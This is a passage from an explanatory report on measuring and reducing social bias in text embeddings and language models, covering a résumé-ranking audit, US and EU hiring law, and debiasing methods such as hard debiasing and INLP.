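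In the model that had not been debiased, bias before fine-tuning was correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Most of this correlation arose because the fine-tuning data contained patterns similar to those in the original training text. In a regression for occupations, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A change in the original model's bias as large as the one the debiasing method produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate. The bias score before fine-tuning therefore helped somewhat to predict bias afterwards, but lowering the score did almost nothing to reduce that later bias.

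Pre-training still affected the bias that remained after fine-tuning. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned the tested groups from the fine-tuning data, bias fell only in models that had not been pre-trained. RoBERTa labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned this from how people use the word online. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had more success in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, where they reduced bias through an extra round of fine-tuning instead of editing the vectors. Some of the improvement carried over to later tasks.

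Bias may carry over more into use when nobody retrains the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias in a language model with the same metric before and after adapting it with prompts, and found that biases can transfer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier research found weak links between bias in a model and bias in its use after fine-tuning, and stronger links in prompted models and summaries.

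### From the embedder to the chatbot

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how an embedding model's bias affects a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. They asked questions whose answer could equally well be a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete?", and gave the language model the single document whose vector was most similar to the question's. They scored both the documents and the answers by the share about women minus the share about men.

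They fine-tuned an embedding model to produce 20 versions, ranging from a strong preference for documents about men to a strong preference for documents about women, and connected each version to six language models. The results were close to a straight line:

bias of the answers = s × bias of the retrieved documents + bias of the language model alone + remainder

The sensitivity, s, measures how closely the answers follow the documents. It was high for gender in all six models. For a second set of questions, about liberal and conservative views, it was lower and varied much more between models.

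The line didn't pass through zero. The original embedding model scored −0.25, and the largest language model, Llama 405B, scored −0.57 without any documents. Together they scored −0.64. For the chatbot's answers to score zero, the embedding model had to score 0.32, which means retrieving documents about women roughly twice as often as documents about men. With a perfectly balanced embedding model, this chatbot would still have named more men. A score of zero for one component is therefore weak evidence about bias in the whole system, as a WEAT score of zero was for pronouns.

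This is the best evidence that an embedding model's bias can drive an application's output, but it doesn't show that WEAT scores would have predicted it. Kim and colleagues measured the model's bias by the documents it retrieved, which tests the search step, and the result depends on the document collection as well as the vectors. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the relationship from one retrieved document to several, using reranking to vary their bias.

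The language model can also change the outcome while the embedding stays the same. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used one embedding model throughout and gave a small Llama model the five most similar passages for each test item. The Llama model's overall score for stereotyping fell from 2.72 without passages to 2.33 or 2.31, depending on the collection. When they also told the model to reason step by step, the score rose to 3.41 or 3.53. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance. A test on the vectors, however, would have given the same result in every case.

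### Associations and decisions in language models

Two newer studies link a language model's internal vectors to its output. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) computes a bias score from the vectors for concepts inside a model. In two Gemma models, this score correlated almost perfectly with a measure of unequal performance. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared seven kinds of stereotype about women in three models' embeddings and outputs. The correlation was 0.55 in Llama-2-Chat (p = 0.0008) and 0.39 in BERT (p = 0.054), while results for the base Llama-2 model were inconsistent. Even in Llama-2-Chat, the embeddings account for only about 30% of the variation in the output. Because the stereotype correlations are calculated within one model, they help an auditor guess which stereotypes that model will express, but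 not which of two models will do more harm.

Expressing a stereotype is also different from acting on it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) compared the two in eight chat models, using Chilean surnames that suggest social class. Ten surnames were typical of the elite, ten were common, and ten were rare, to check that the models weren't just reacting to unusual names. The study measured association by having each model spread 100 points over possible schools and universities for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions by having each model score 192 invented candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed.

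Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, but their decisions barely differed between the two groups. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a difference of 62 points, yet its decision scores for elite and common names differed by only 0.01. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, 7 points, and was the only model whose decisions gave elite names a nominally significant advantage. That advantage was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For five models, an equivalence test showed that any difference in decisions was within a tenth of a standard deviation.

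Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong link as well as with none. The decisions also varied so little that there was hardly anything to predict. The individual results are more informative, because Gemini shows that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions when it has relevant evidence about a candidate.

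The study used prompts to measure associations in chat models. It did not test embedding models or examine any vectors. A chat model can disregard a surname when it scores a candidate, but a cosine similarity score changes whenever the surname moves the résumé's vector towards or away from the advert's.

### Where similarity makes the decision

This difference may explain the mixed results. Tests on the vectors should predict harm best where the application bases its decisions directly on the similarity between vectors, and less well where a trained layer comes between the vectors and the result. This is an inference, since none of the studies was designed to test it.

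Tests on the vectors are better at predicting bias in an application that compares the vectors directly than in one that trains a classifier on them. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and putting a man's name on a woman's résumé changes its vector by (0.02, 0). The résumé's cosine similarity to a job advert at (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, which an auditor can calculate from the vectors alone. A trained classifier instead multiplies the résumé's vector by learned weights. With weights of (0, 5), changing the name has no effect, but with weights of (10, 5), it raises the score by 0.2. The weights depend on the training labels, so a test on the embedding alone cannot determine how the name will affect the score.

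Most of the studies fit this explanation. Correlations were weak for hate speech detection and after fine-tuning, where training changes how the system uses the vectors. They were strong for gender in the chatbot study, where the system chose the document by similarity and the language model's answer often reflected it.

Pronoun resolution fits less well, because it uses a trained neural network yet had some of the highest correlations. These were just as high for sentences whose grammar showed whom the pronoun meant, so the network probably wasn't just relying on stereotypes for lack of other clues. A better explanation is that the network has to link jobs with pronouns, the same relationship that the matched WEAT measures. A trained layer may therefore do little to weaken a test's prediction if the layer uses the vectors in the same way as the test.

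Tests on the vectors may predict harm poorly even when an application ranks results by similarity. In Dutta's test of police reports, cosines alone decided the order, but the Spearman correlation between the six models' average cosine gaps and their rank shifts was −0.03. Testing in only one language can also miss effects that appear in others. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), switching between gendered word forms in short queries left the top ten results unchanged in English and Dutch but changed them in French, Spanish and German.

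An association test should be most useful for the résumé ranker if it uses real résumés and adverts in the right language, and if the auditor compares the gap it finds with the distance between neighbouring candidates. A WEAT on single words meets none of these conditions. No study cited here has compared WEAT scores with shortlists from a system like the firm's, so it is unknown how well the scores would predict its results.

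### Red flags and green lights

Bias found in the vectors justifies a test of the application and helps the auditor decide where to start. If the vectors link women's names with nursing, she should run matched résumés for nursing and engineering adverts first. The link alone doesn't show that anyone loses an interview. It would also be a mistake to reject a model for an alternative whose only advantage is a lower WEAT score.

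The lower-scoring of two models is more likely to be the fairer one in use when the correlation (r) between test scores and bias in use is higher. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is about 86% for a correlation of 0.9, as in the matched pronoun tests, and 56% for a correlation of 0.2, only slightly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

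An application may still cause harm when an association test detects no bias in its embeddings. The test may have used the wrong words or been too unreliable to detect a real bias, or the harm may come from another part of the system. The firm should run the matched-input test regardless of the WEAT result.

One test on the vectors does give a narrow guarantee. If changing the name moves a résumé's vector by a distance of e, and all vectors have length 1, its cosine with any possible advert changes by at most e. An applicant whose score is more than e from the cut-off stays on the same side of it. This helps only if the two vectors are extremely close. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, two versions of a résumé are √(2 − 2 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.014 apart, and a change of 0.014 in the score could move an applicant past several others. The guarantee also covers only the names the auditor tried,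 so it doesn't rule out bias from dialect or the mention of a women's college.

The firm rarely needs this worst case because it already has the adverts. Once it has embedded both versions of a résumé, it can compare them with an advert by computing two more cosines, then find each version's rank by counting the résumés that score higher.

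## Deciding which biases are harmful in the application

The firm's auditor has now found that the vectors link men's names with engineering, that a probe can guess gender from résumés without names, and that replacing a white name with a Black one moves some applicants out of the top 40. Somebody has to decide which of these findings the firm must act on, because another test won't settle that. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice by its consequences and conclude that no algorithm alone can eliminate it, because recognising it takes knowledge of a society and its ethical problems.

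### Five questions about each finding

The firm can make its judgements more consistent by asking the same questions about every association it finds:

1. Does the association change an outcome? If the shortlist stays the same with and without it, the firm can record the finding and move on, unless the output itself demeans or stereotypes someone.
2. Who bears the cost, and have they already lost out in the firm's hiring before?
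3. How bad is the outcome, and can anyone undo it?
4. Is the association relevant to the task?
5. Would removing it hurt the same group?

For the second and third questions, the number of people affected matters as well as the size of the gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the selection rate was 9.4% with white names and 8.0% with Black names. If 5,000 Black applicants a year send the firm a résumé, about 70 of them miss a shortlist they would have reached with a white name. They never learn why, so they can't appeal. If other employers use the same embedding model, the same people may miss their shortlists too.

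The fourth question is easy to answer too generously. Speaking Spanish is relevant to a translator's job, and Hispanic surnames are associated with speaking Spanish, but the résumé already lists the applicant's languages. Using the surname only adds errors about people who have a Hispanic surname but don't speak Spanish, or the reverse.

The fifth question helps avoid remedies that backfire. If the firm deletes everything that reveals gender, an applicant who was president of a society for women engineers loses the line that shows she can run an organisation, while a man who was president of a chess club keeps his.

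### Names in film reviews

Packer and colleagues describe two imaginary developers to show that whether a bias is harmful depends on the application. Tia wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative. She has only 2,000 reviews for training, so she uses a pretrained word embedding. She sees from the WEAT scores that some embeddings place certain names closer to pleasant words, and wonders whether this affects her classifier.

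To find out, she takes the 100 shortest reviews in her test set, adds "reviewed by" and a name to the end, and compares the average scores for different groups of names. The scores differ between groups, and the differences depend on the embedding. Packer and colleagues also trained a classifier without any ready-made embedding, and concluded that the effect came from the embeddings and not from the 2,000 reviews.

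Such an effect matters more if Tia uses the scores to set actors' pay than if she uses them to choose a film to watch, partly because setting pay involves averaging scores over many reviews. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, each review's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an actor's name lowers the score by 0.02. In a single review, the random error hides the effect of the name. Over 400 reviews, the average's random error shrinks to 0.2/√400 = 0.01, but the effect of the name is still 0.02. If the actor's average should have been 0.60 and her pay is proportional to it, she earns 3.3% less on every contract.

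Tia can't tell from her test how large this effect would be. Names have more influence in short texts, so testing on the 100 shortest reviews probably exaggerates it. She also varied the reviewer's name, whereas the pay decision depends on the actor's. Before using the classifier for pay decisions, she should swap actors' names in reviews of ordinary length.

### The engineer's pronoun

The second developer, Tamera, is building the messaging app that ranks suggested replies by their cosine with the incoming message. She writes template questions such as "Will the plumber be there today?" and calculates, for each one,

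bias = cos(question, "Yes, she will") − cos(question, "Yes, he will")

She adds up the results for each of 200 occupations, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It doesn't bother her that questions about a waitress favour "she", but many of the other results do.

"Waitress" means a woman, while "engineer" only makes a man more likely. Suppose 85% of the engineers that people write about are men. An app that suggests pronouns and has no other information is right most often if it always puts "he" first. Its users then see "he" first in 100% of these conversations, and all the mistakes are about women. Ranking by likelihood can therefore exaggerate an association even when the association is accurate.

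The harm is small each time, since the user can ignore the suggestion and type her own reply, but it may happen thousands of times a day. Tamera could accept this harm or show both replies unless the message already contains a pronoun. If the app sent the top reply automatically, its users would misgender people without having chosen to. If a marketplace used the same vectors to decide which profiles to show someone searching for an engineer, women could lose paid work.

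### Associations that match the world

Some people defend associations like the one between men and engineering on the grounds that they are true. The best evidence for this defence is that the gender associations of occupation words in GloVe correlate at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in American statistics for 2015. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.84 between the gender associations of unisex first names, such as Kelly and Tracy, and the share of people with those names who were women in the 1990 census.

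A high correlation shows that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order, but they may still exaggerate the differences. If three occupations are 20%, 50% and 80% female and an embedding represents them as 5%, 50% and 95% female, the correlation is exactly 1. The study of word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia found that stereotyped words were more gendered in the vectors than in the text. The statistics also describe one country in one year, so a firm hiring elsewhere can't assume the same associations are accurate there.

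The case for keeping accurate associations is that they give a system useful information. A machine learning system can't learn anything without bias in the sense of prior information. Because most people called Tracy are women, for example, associating the name with women helps software work out whom "she" refers to. Correcting the association between gender and engineering also requires deciding what the right value is. It could be an even split, the share of women among engineering graduates or their share among a firm's applicants, and each choice is a judgement about society. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues don't think prejudice can be entirely eliminated from a system that learns from human culture, and argue that developers must compensate for it instead.

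A major reason not to repeat a correlation is that it may result from an injustice people could correct, and software that nobody re-examines may preserve it for a long time. Women's share of a trade today partly reflects whom employers hired and colleges admitted decades ago. If a tool ranks women lower for engineering jobs because few engineers are women, fewer women get interviews, and the next model learns from text about a profession that still has few women.

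The defence from accuracy has a simpler answer in the case of the résumé ranker. The correlation of 0.90 concerns who holds a job, while the firm wants to know who would do it well. Once a résumé shows an engineering degree and ten years of relevant work, women's share of the profession adds little or no information about that applicant.

The imbalance already affects the shortlist through who applies. Suppose 60 women and 340 men apply for an engineering job and are equally qualified. At equal selection rates, the top 40 contains 6 women and 34 men. If the association between men and engineering halves women's selection rate relative to men's, the top 40 contains about 3 women and 37 men. Women's share falls from 15% to 8% because the imbalance now affects the tool's selection rates as well as the applicant pool.

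Treating everyone's text alike may not be enough. Suppose the embedding places résumés with a three-year gap further from every job advert. A man and a woman with the same gap lose the same number of places, but if more women have taken time off to care for children, more women miss the shortlist. Swapping the names on the résumés wouldn't reveal this. Equal treatment can also make a system worse for everyone. A medical search engine that ignored sex would give poorer answers about pregnancy and prostate cancer. How far an employer should allow for such differences is one of the most disputed questions in American discrimination law.

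### Unequal results in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended this to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with performance in the jobs concerned. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case proceeds in three steps, as the Justice Department's lawyers explain in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

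1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The practice here is the firm's ranking, and the question at the second step is whether cosine similarity measures suitability for the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, makes this the central question for any screening device. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. If the ranking mostly reflects how closely an applicant's writing style matches the advert's, the firm will struggle to show that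 it measures suitability.

The federal government now wants a much narrower test. In the opinion of 9 June 2026, which the EEOC had requested, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the applicant must prove that the practice caused the gap and that the alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. Disparate impact would then serve only to uncover practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination.

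This reading fits embeddings badly because a ranking model has no intentions to uncover, and the firm that uses it may not know that it responds to names. Burrows objects that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. It lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), so employers can still be liable. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private applicants can still sue. The main change so far is in federal enforcement, where the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports.

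The bias in the firm's first harm statement, about African American names, would be hard to defend even on the narrow reading. The matched-input test isolates the name as the cause, a name has no plausible connection with the work, and deleting it has almost no downside. The case against the bias in the second statement is less clear, because a court that accepted the narrow reading might well find it rational to rank applicants by how closely their text matches an advert, even if people who write in a dialect do worse.

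The firm also takes a legal risk if it changes results after seeing them broken down by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The majority allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The firm therefore takes less legal risk by fixing the ranking before the next advert than by rearranging a live shortlist.

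### The four-fifths calculation

The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose 60 of 400 women and 100 of 500 men reach the shortlist over several adverts. The selection rates are 15% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

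A two-proportion test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. The overall selection rate is 160/900 = 0.178, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.178 × 0.822 × (1/400 + 1/500)) = 0.0256

The difference of 0.05 is 1.95 standard errors from zero (p = 0.051). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.56 to 1.00. The ratio fails the guideline, but the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

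The ratio and the p-value can disagree in either direction, because the ratio ignores the number of applicants:

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 60 of 400 | 100 of 500 | 0.75 | 0.051 |
| 600 of 4,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 0.75 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,800 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Below 0.001 |

Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above it may count if the difference matters both statistically and in practice. The firm shouldn't treat 0.80 as a sharp line, because replacing three men with three women on the list of 160 would have made the ratio 0.81.

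The ratio also depends on how selective the stage is. If a first check passes 99% of men and 97% of women, the ratio is 0.98, even though women fail three times as often. The firm also can't rely on balanced hiring at the end of the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair final result doesn't excuse a stage that unfairly screens people out.

A ratio above four-fifths doesn't clear the firm morally either. In the matched-input example, the selection rates of 8.0% and 9.4% give a ratio of 0.85, although the résumés differed only in name. In an audit of real applicants, a ratio of 0.75 could partly reflect differences in qualifications. The four-fifths guideline is a reason to investigate, and the five questions still apply to whatever the firm finds.

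Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* ended the Labor Department's version for federal contractors on 26 October 2026. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires selection methods to relate to the job. The EEOC plans to rescind its copy too, though the law firm Ogletree notes that the agency's agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change existing law. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Nobody had reported a final rule by early December 2026, so the EEOC's copy appears to still be in force.

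In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting employers' regular EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports. Some state laws may still require firms to gather data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. The arithmetic remains useful whatever happens to the guidelines, because applicants who sue still have to prove a gap.

### New York City and the European Union

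New York City has enforced an audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

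For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This could hide a disparity at the higher cut-off a firm uses to select applicants. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and 100 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If recruiters select the top 40, and these are 10 women and 30 men, the selection rates are 5% and 15%, and the ratio is 0.33. The firm should report the rates at the cut-off its recruiters use.

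The European Union's AI Act regulates a system's design as well as its results. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer of such a system must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The developer must also ensure that people can oversee the system properly. An employer that uses the system to help decide about applicants must tell them. A firm that builds its own ranker has both sets of duties.

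These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for systems on the Act's main high-risk list, which includes recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

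The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters to an auditor who needs applicants' ethnicity to compare selection rates. Older EU laws against indirect discrimination still apply. If a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

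### Who should decide

The auditor shouldn't make these judgements alone, because her expertise is in measurement. Hiring managers know what a job requires, but they may also want to defend their past choices. The firm should give the decision to a named person who has the authority to stop the tool and must write down answers to the five questions, with reasons. A lawyer can tell that person what the law requires, but the firm may have a duty to do more.

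Applicants know things that none of these people do. Someone who founded a society for women engineers can say whether she would want the firm to delete it from her résumé. The firm could pay a small panel of past applicants, including some it rejected, and staff from the groups concerned. They will find it easier to judge two versions of a shortlist than a table of effect sizes. Recording each objection and requiring the decision-maker to answer it would be better than a majority vote, which disabled people or members of a minority caste would usually lose.

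Participation also has limits, because a panel that shares a stereotype may not notice it. The member of the public who found it realistic that AI agents playing women were quicker to set off a siren is an example. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues discuss three common recommendations: open algorithms that courts and citizens can inspect, more diverse developers, and cooperation with experts on historical inequality. They consider all three helpful and perhaps necessary, but not sufficient, because the prejudice comes from ordinary language. The firm should therefore also let rejected applicants ask for a recruiter to read their résumé, so that they can challenge a judgement the panel got wrong.

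The same association can get opposite verdicts in two applications, as these five examples show for the résumé ranker and the film service:

| Flagged association | Résumé ranker | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| African American names lie further from positive words | Harmful if it lowers applicants' ranks enough to cost them interviews. It has nothing to do with the job. | Minor if a film with a Black actor drops a few places for one viewer. Harmful if the service pays producers by views. |
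| Men's names lie closer to engineering and women's names to nursing | Harmful if it moves anyone across the cut-off, even though it matches employment statistics. | Harmless in most searches. Worth correcting if a request for films about engineers brings up only men. |
| "Waitress" lies closer to female words than "waiter" does | Harmful if the two words get different scores for the same restaurant job. | Useful to someone who wants a film about a waitress. |
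| Text in a non-standard dialect lies further from text in standard English | Harmful unless the job requires standard English. | Harmful but less serious. Some viewers get worse results, though they can try other words. |
| Mentions of gay and lesbian organisations reveal sexual orientation | Harmful if the orientation changes the rank. Experience of running such an organisation should still count. | Useful. Without this information, gay and lesbian viewers would find it harder to get the films they ask for. |

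## Removing group information from the text or the vectors

If the firm decides that an applicant's name must not affect the ranking, it can delete names from the résumés before embedding them, or it can change the vectors afterwards. Editing the text is easier to check, because anyone can read the result. Changing the vectors can remove clues to an applicant's group that nobody thought to list, but it may remove useful information too.

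### Deleting names and other clues from the text

Software can find names, pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and gendered nouns, then delete them or replace them with neutral words ("parent" for "mother", "firefighter" for "fireman"). If two résumés differ only in the name, deleting it makes the texts identical, so they get the same vector and the same score. Editing the vectors doesn't guarantee this. Deleting names does so only if the software finds every name, so the auditor should check whether it misses some groups' names more often than others'.

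*What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) gives an example of how much names can affect the similarity between embeddings. In one story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a second, Jelani does the same in different words, and in a third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models placed the first story closer to the third than to the second.

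The researchers then had a language model delete the names of people, places and organisations before embedding. They wrote ten sets of three paragraphs like the bird stories. The AUC for telling matching paragraphs from non-matching ones was between 0.07 and 0.71 with names (guessing gives 0.5) and between 0.94 and 1.00 without them. These sets exaggerate the problem, because the names always pointed to the wrong answer. A second test compared cosines with people's ratings of summaries of 100 texts. Deleting names raised the correlation for 13 of the 14 models, but the gain was small in the newer ones. The correlation rose from 0.366 to 0.382 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for one Voyage AI model.

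The firm couldn't copy these instructions because they tell the language model to keep "he" and "she" and to delete organisations, which on a résumé would include employers and universities. The firm also needs to check that the model changes nothing else, since a model that reads a name may reword the text around it. A short program can compare the original résumé with the edited one and reject any edit that isn't a deletion or an approved replacement.

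This kind of scrubbing leaves other clues to gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, who tested nine embedding models on synthetic profiles, trained a neural network to predict gender from each profile. It was 97% to 99.5% accurate with the original biographies and 74.5% to 80% accurate with the scrubbed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy after scrubbing was highest with vectors from text-embedding-3-large. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from occupation, which the firm needs to keep. Even this incomplete removal greatly raised the share of qualified women whom the scoring models found.

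The two researchers cite earlier work that went further by translating each text into another language and back to reduce differences in style. On real résumés, this could also make technical terms less precise, so the firm would have to check that qualified people still rank well.

### Projecting out a direction

The best-known way to edit vectors is hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016 for word vectors. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explain how it works:

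1. Choose pairs of words that differ in gender, such as "man" and "woman", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the single direction that best accounts for these differences, and scale it to length 1. Call it g.
3. Neutralise the words that should have no gender, such as "doctor", by subtracting the part of each vector w that lies along g: w′ = w − (w · g)g.
4. Equalise the gendered pairs, so that "man" and "woman" are equally far from every neutral word.

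Someone has to decide which words to neutralise, which is easy for "doctor" but not for "beard". Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled some words by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from their vectors. As the FCA note points out, the classifier therefore relies on the same vectors that the method assumes are biased.

The main weakness of neutralising is that words with the same stereotype can remain close to each other. Suppose gender is the first of three numbers, with "she" at (−1, 0, 0), "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" at (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48). All three vectors have length 1. The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is 0.6, and the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.36 + 0.512 = 0.87. Neutralising the two jobs sets their first number to 0, which gives (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.64, 0.48), each of length 0.8. The cosine between "nurse" and "she" is now 0, so a test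 that uses gendered words detects no bias. But the cosine between the two jobs is still 0.512/0.64 = 0.80, so a classifier that learns to rate receptionists lower will probably rate nurses lower too.

### How much remains after projection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remained in the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she" before debiasing, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups without using the gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% after.

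A gender classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested on 4,000 others was still 89% accurate after debiasing, down from 98%. A third test counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. This count still correlated with the word's original bias at 0.69, compared with 0.74 before debiasing. Male names also remained significantly closer to career words than female names did. GN-GloVe, which retrains GloVe to concentrate gender in one number that users can then drop, did little better. Clusters matched gender for 86% of its words, and the classifier was right for 97%.

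Some of this separation just reflects topic. The 500 male words include "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and any embedding that still captures relationships between sports terms will group these together. The experiments show that lowering the score along g, the measure of success at the time, left most of the gender information in place, but they don't show that anyone would be treated unfairly. Gonen and Goldberg worried about a résumé classifier that isn't given gender but learns to favour words that men tend to use.

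The FCA pilot found the same in more embeddings and for more characteristics. Dwyer and colleagues took three sets of word vectors and three models that produce vectors on demand, and applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, one after another. A simple classifier could still predict which way the most biased words had leaned before debiasing, with at least 77% accuracy for every characteristic in every embedding and 92% for gender in GloVe. Part of the reason is that g was a poor summary of the variation. It explained about 60% of the variation in the gender pairs in the original work, but less than 40% for every characteristic in five of the pilot's six embeddings.

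Debiasing also led to more wrong answers and more biased ones when the researchers tested six embeddings on 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to ...". Across the six embeddings, wrong answers rose from 226 to 382 out of 570, and answers the researchers judged biased rose from about 85 to about 200. After debiasing, GPT-2 completed every analogy about men and women with "uncle", and spaCy completed ten of the fifteen about rich and poor with "unemployed".

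The rise in biased answers may be partly an artefact. Words in the defining pairs, including "uncle" and "unemployed", keep their positions along the removed direction, while ordinary words lose theirs. An analogy that adds "poor" and subtracts "rich" therefore gives a result near the few words that still vary in this direction. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, although three of the models were built for text in context and two of them were already bad at analogies.

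### Removing the right direction, or several

Hard debiasing uses pairs like "he" and "she" to find the direction it removes. Mean projection instead uses the items the firm wants to make indistinguishable, and removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

If the earlier example also includes "engineer" at (0.6, −0.8, 0) and "mechanic" at (0.6, −0.64, −0.48), the female jobs average (−0.6, 0.72, 0.24) and the male jobs average the opposite. Removing the direction between these averages moves "nurse" and "mechanic" to (0, 0.08, −0.24), and "receptionist" and "engineer" to (0, −0.08, 0.24). The two female jobs are no longer neighbours, and no classifier could tell the female jobs from the male ones. However, the vectors have also lost the difference between a nurse and a mechanic. Real vectors have hundreds more numbers that can hold that difference, so the damage is much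 smaller, but removing a group's stereotyped associations always risks removing some of the meaning that the associated words share.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues later applied to BERT. It removes the directions that one linear classifier after another uses to predict the group, until a new classifier does no better than guessing. If w₀, w₁ and so on are the directions, each of length 1, the whole procedure multiplies every vector by

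P = (I − w_m w_mᵀ) ... (I − w₁w₁ᵀ)(I − w₀w₀ᵀ)

where I leaves a vector unchanged and each bracket removes one direction. Repetition can go too far, as the repeat of the BERT word-class experiment showed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single mean projection on gender in word vectors. Both protected about equally well against linear classifiers, and the single projection changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. INLP gave better WEAT results, which the paper leaves as an open question.

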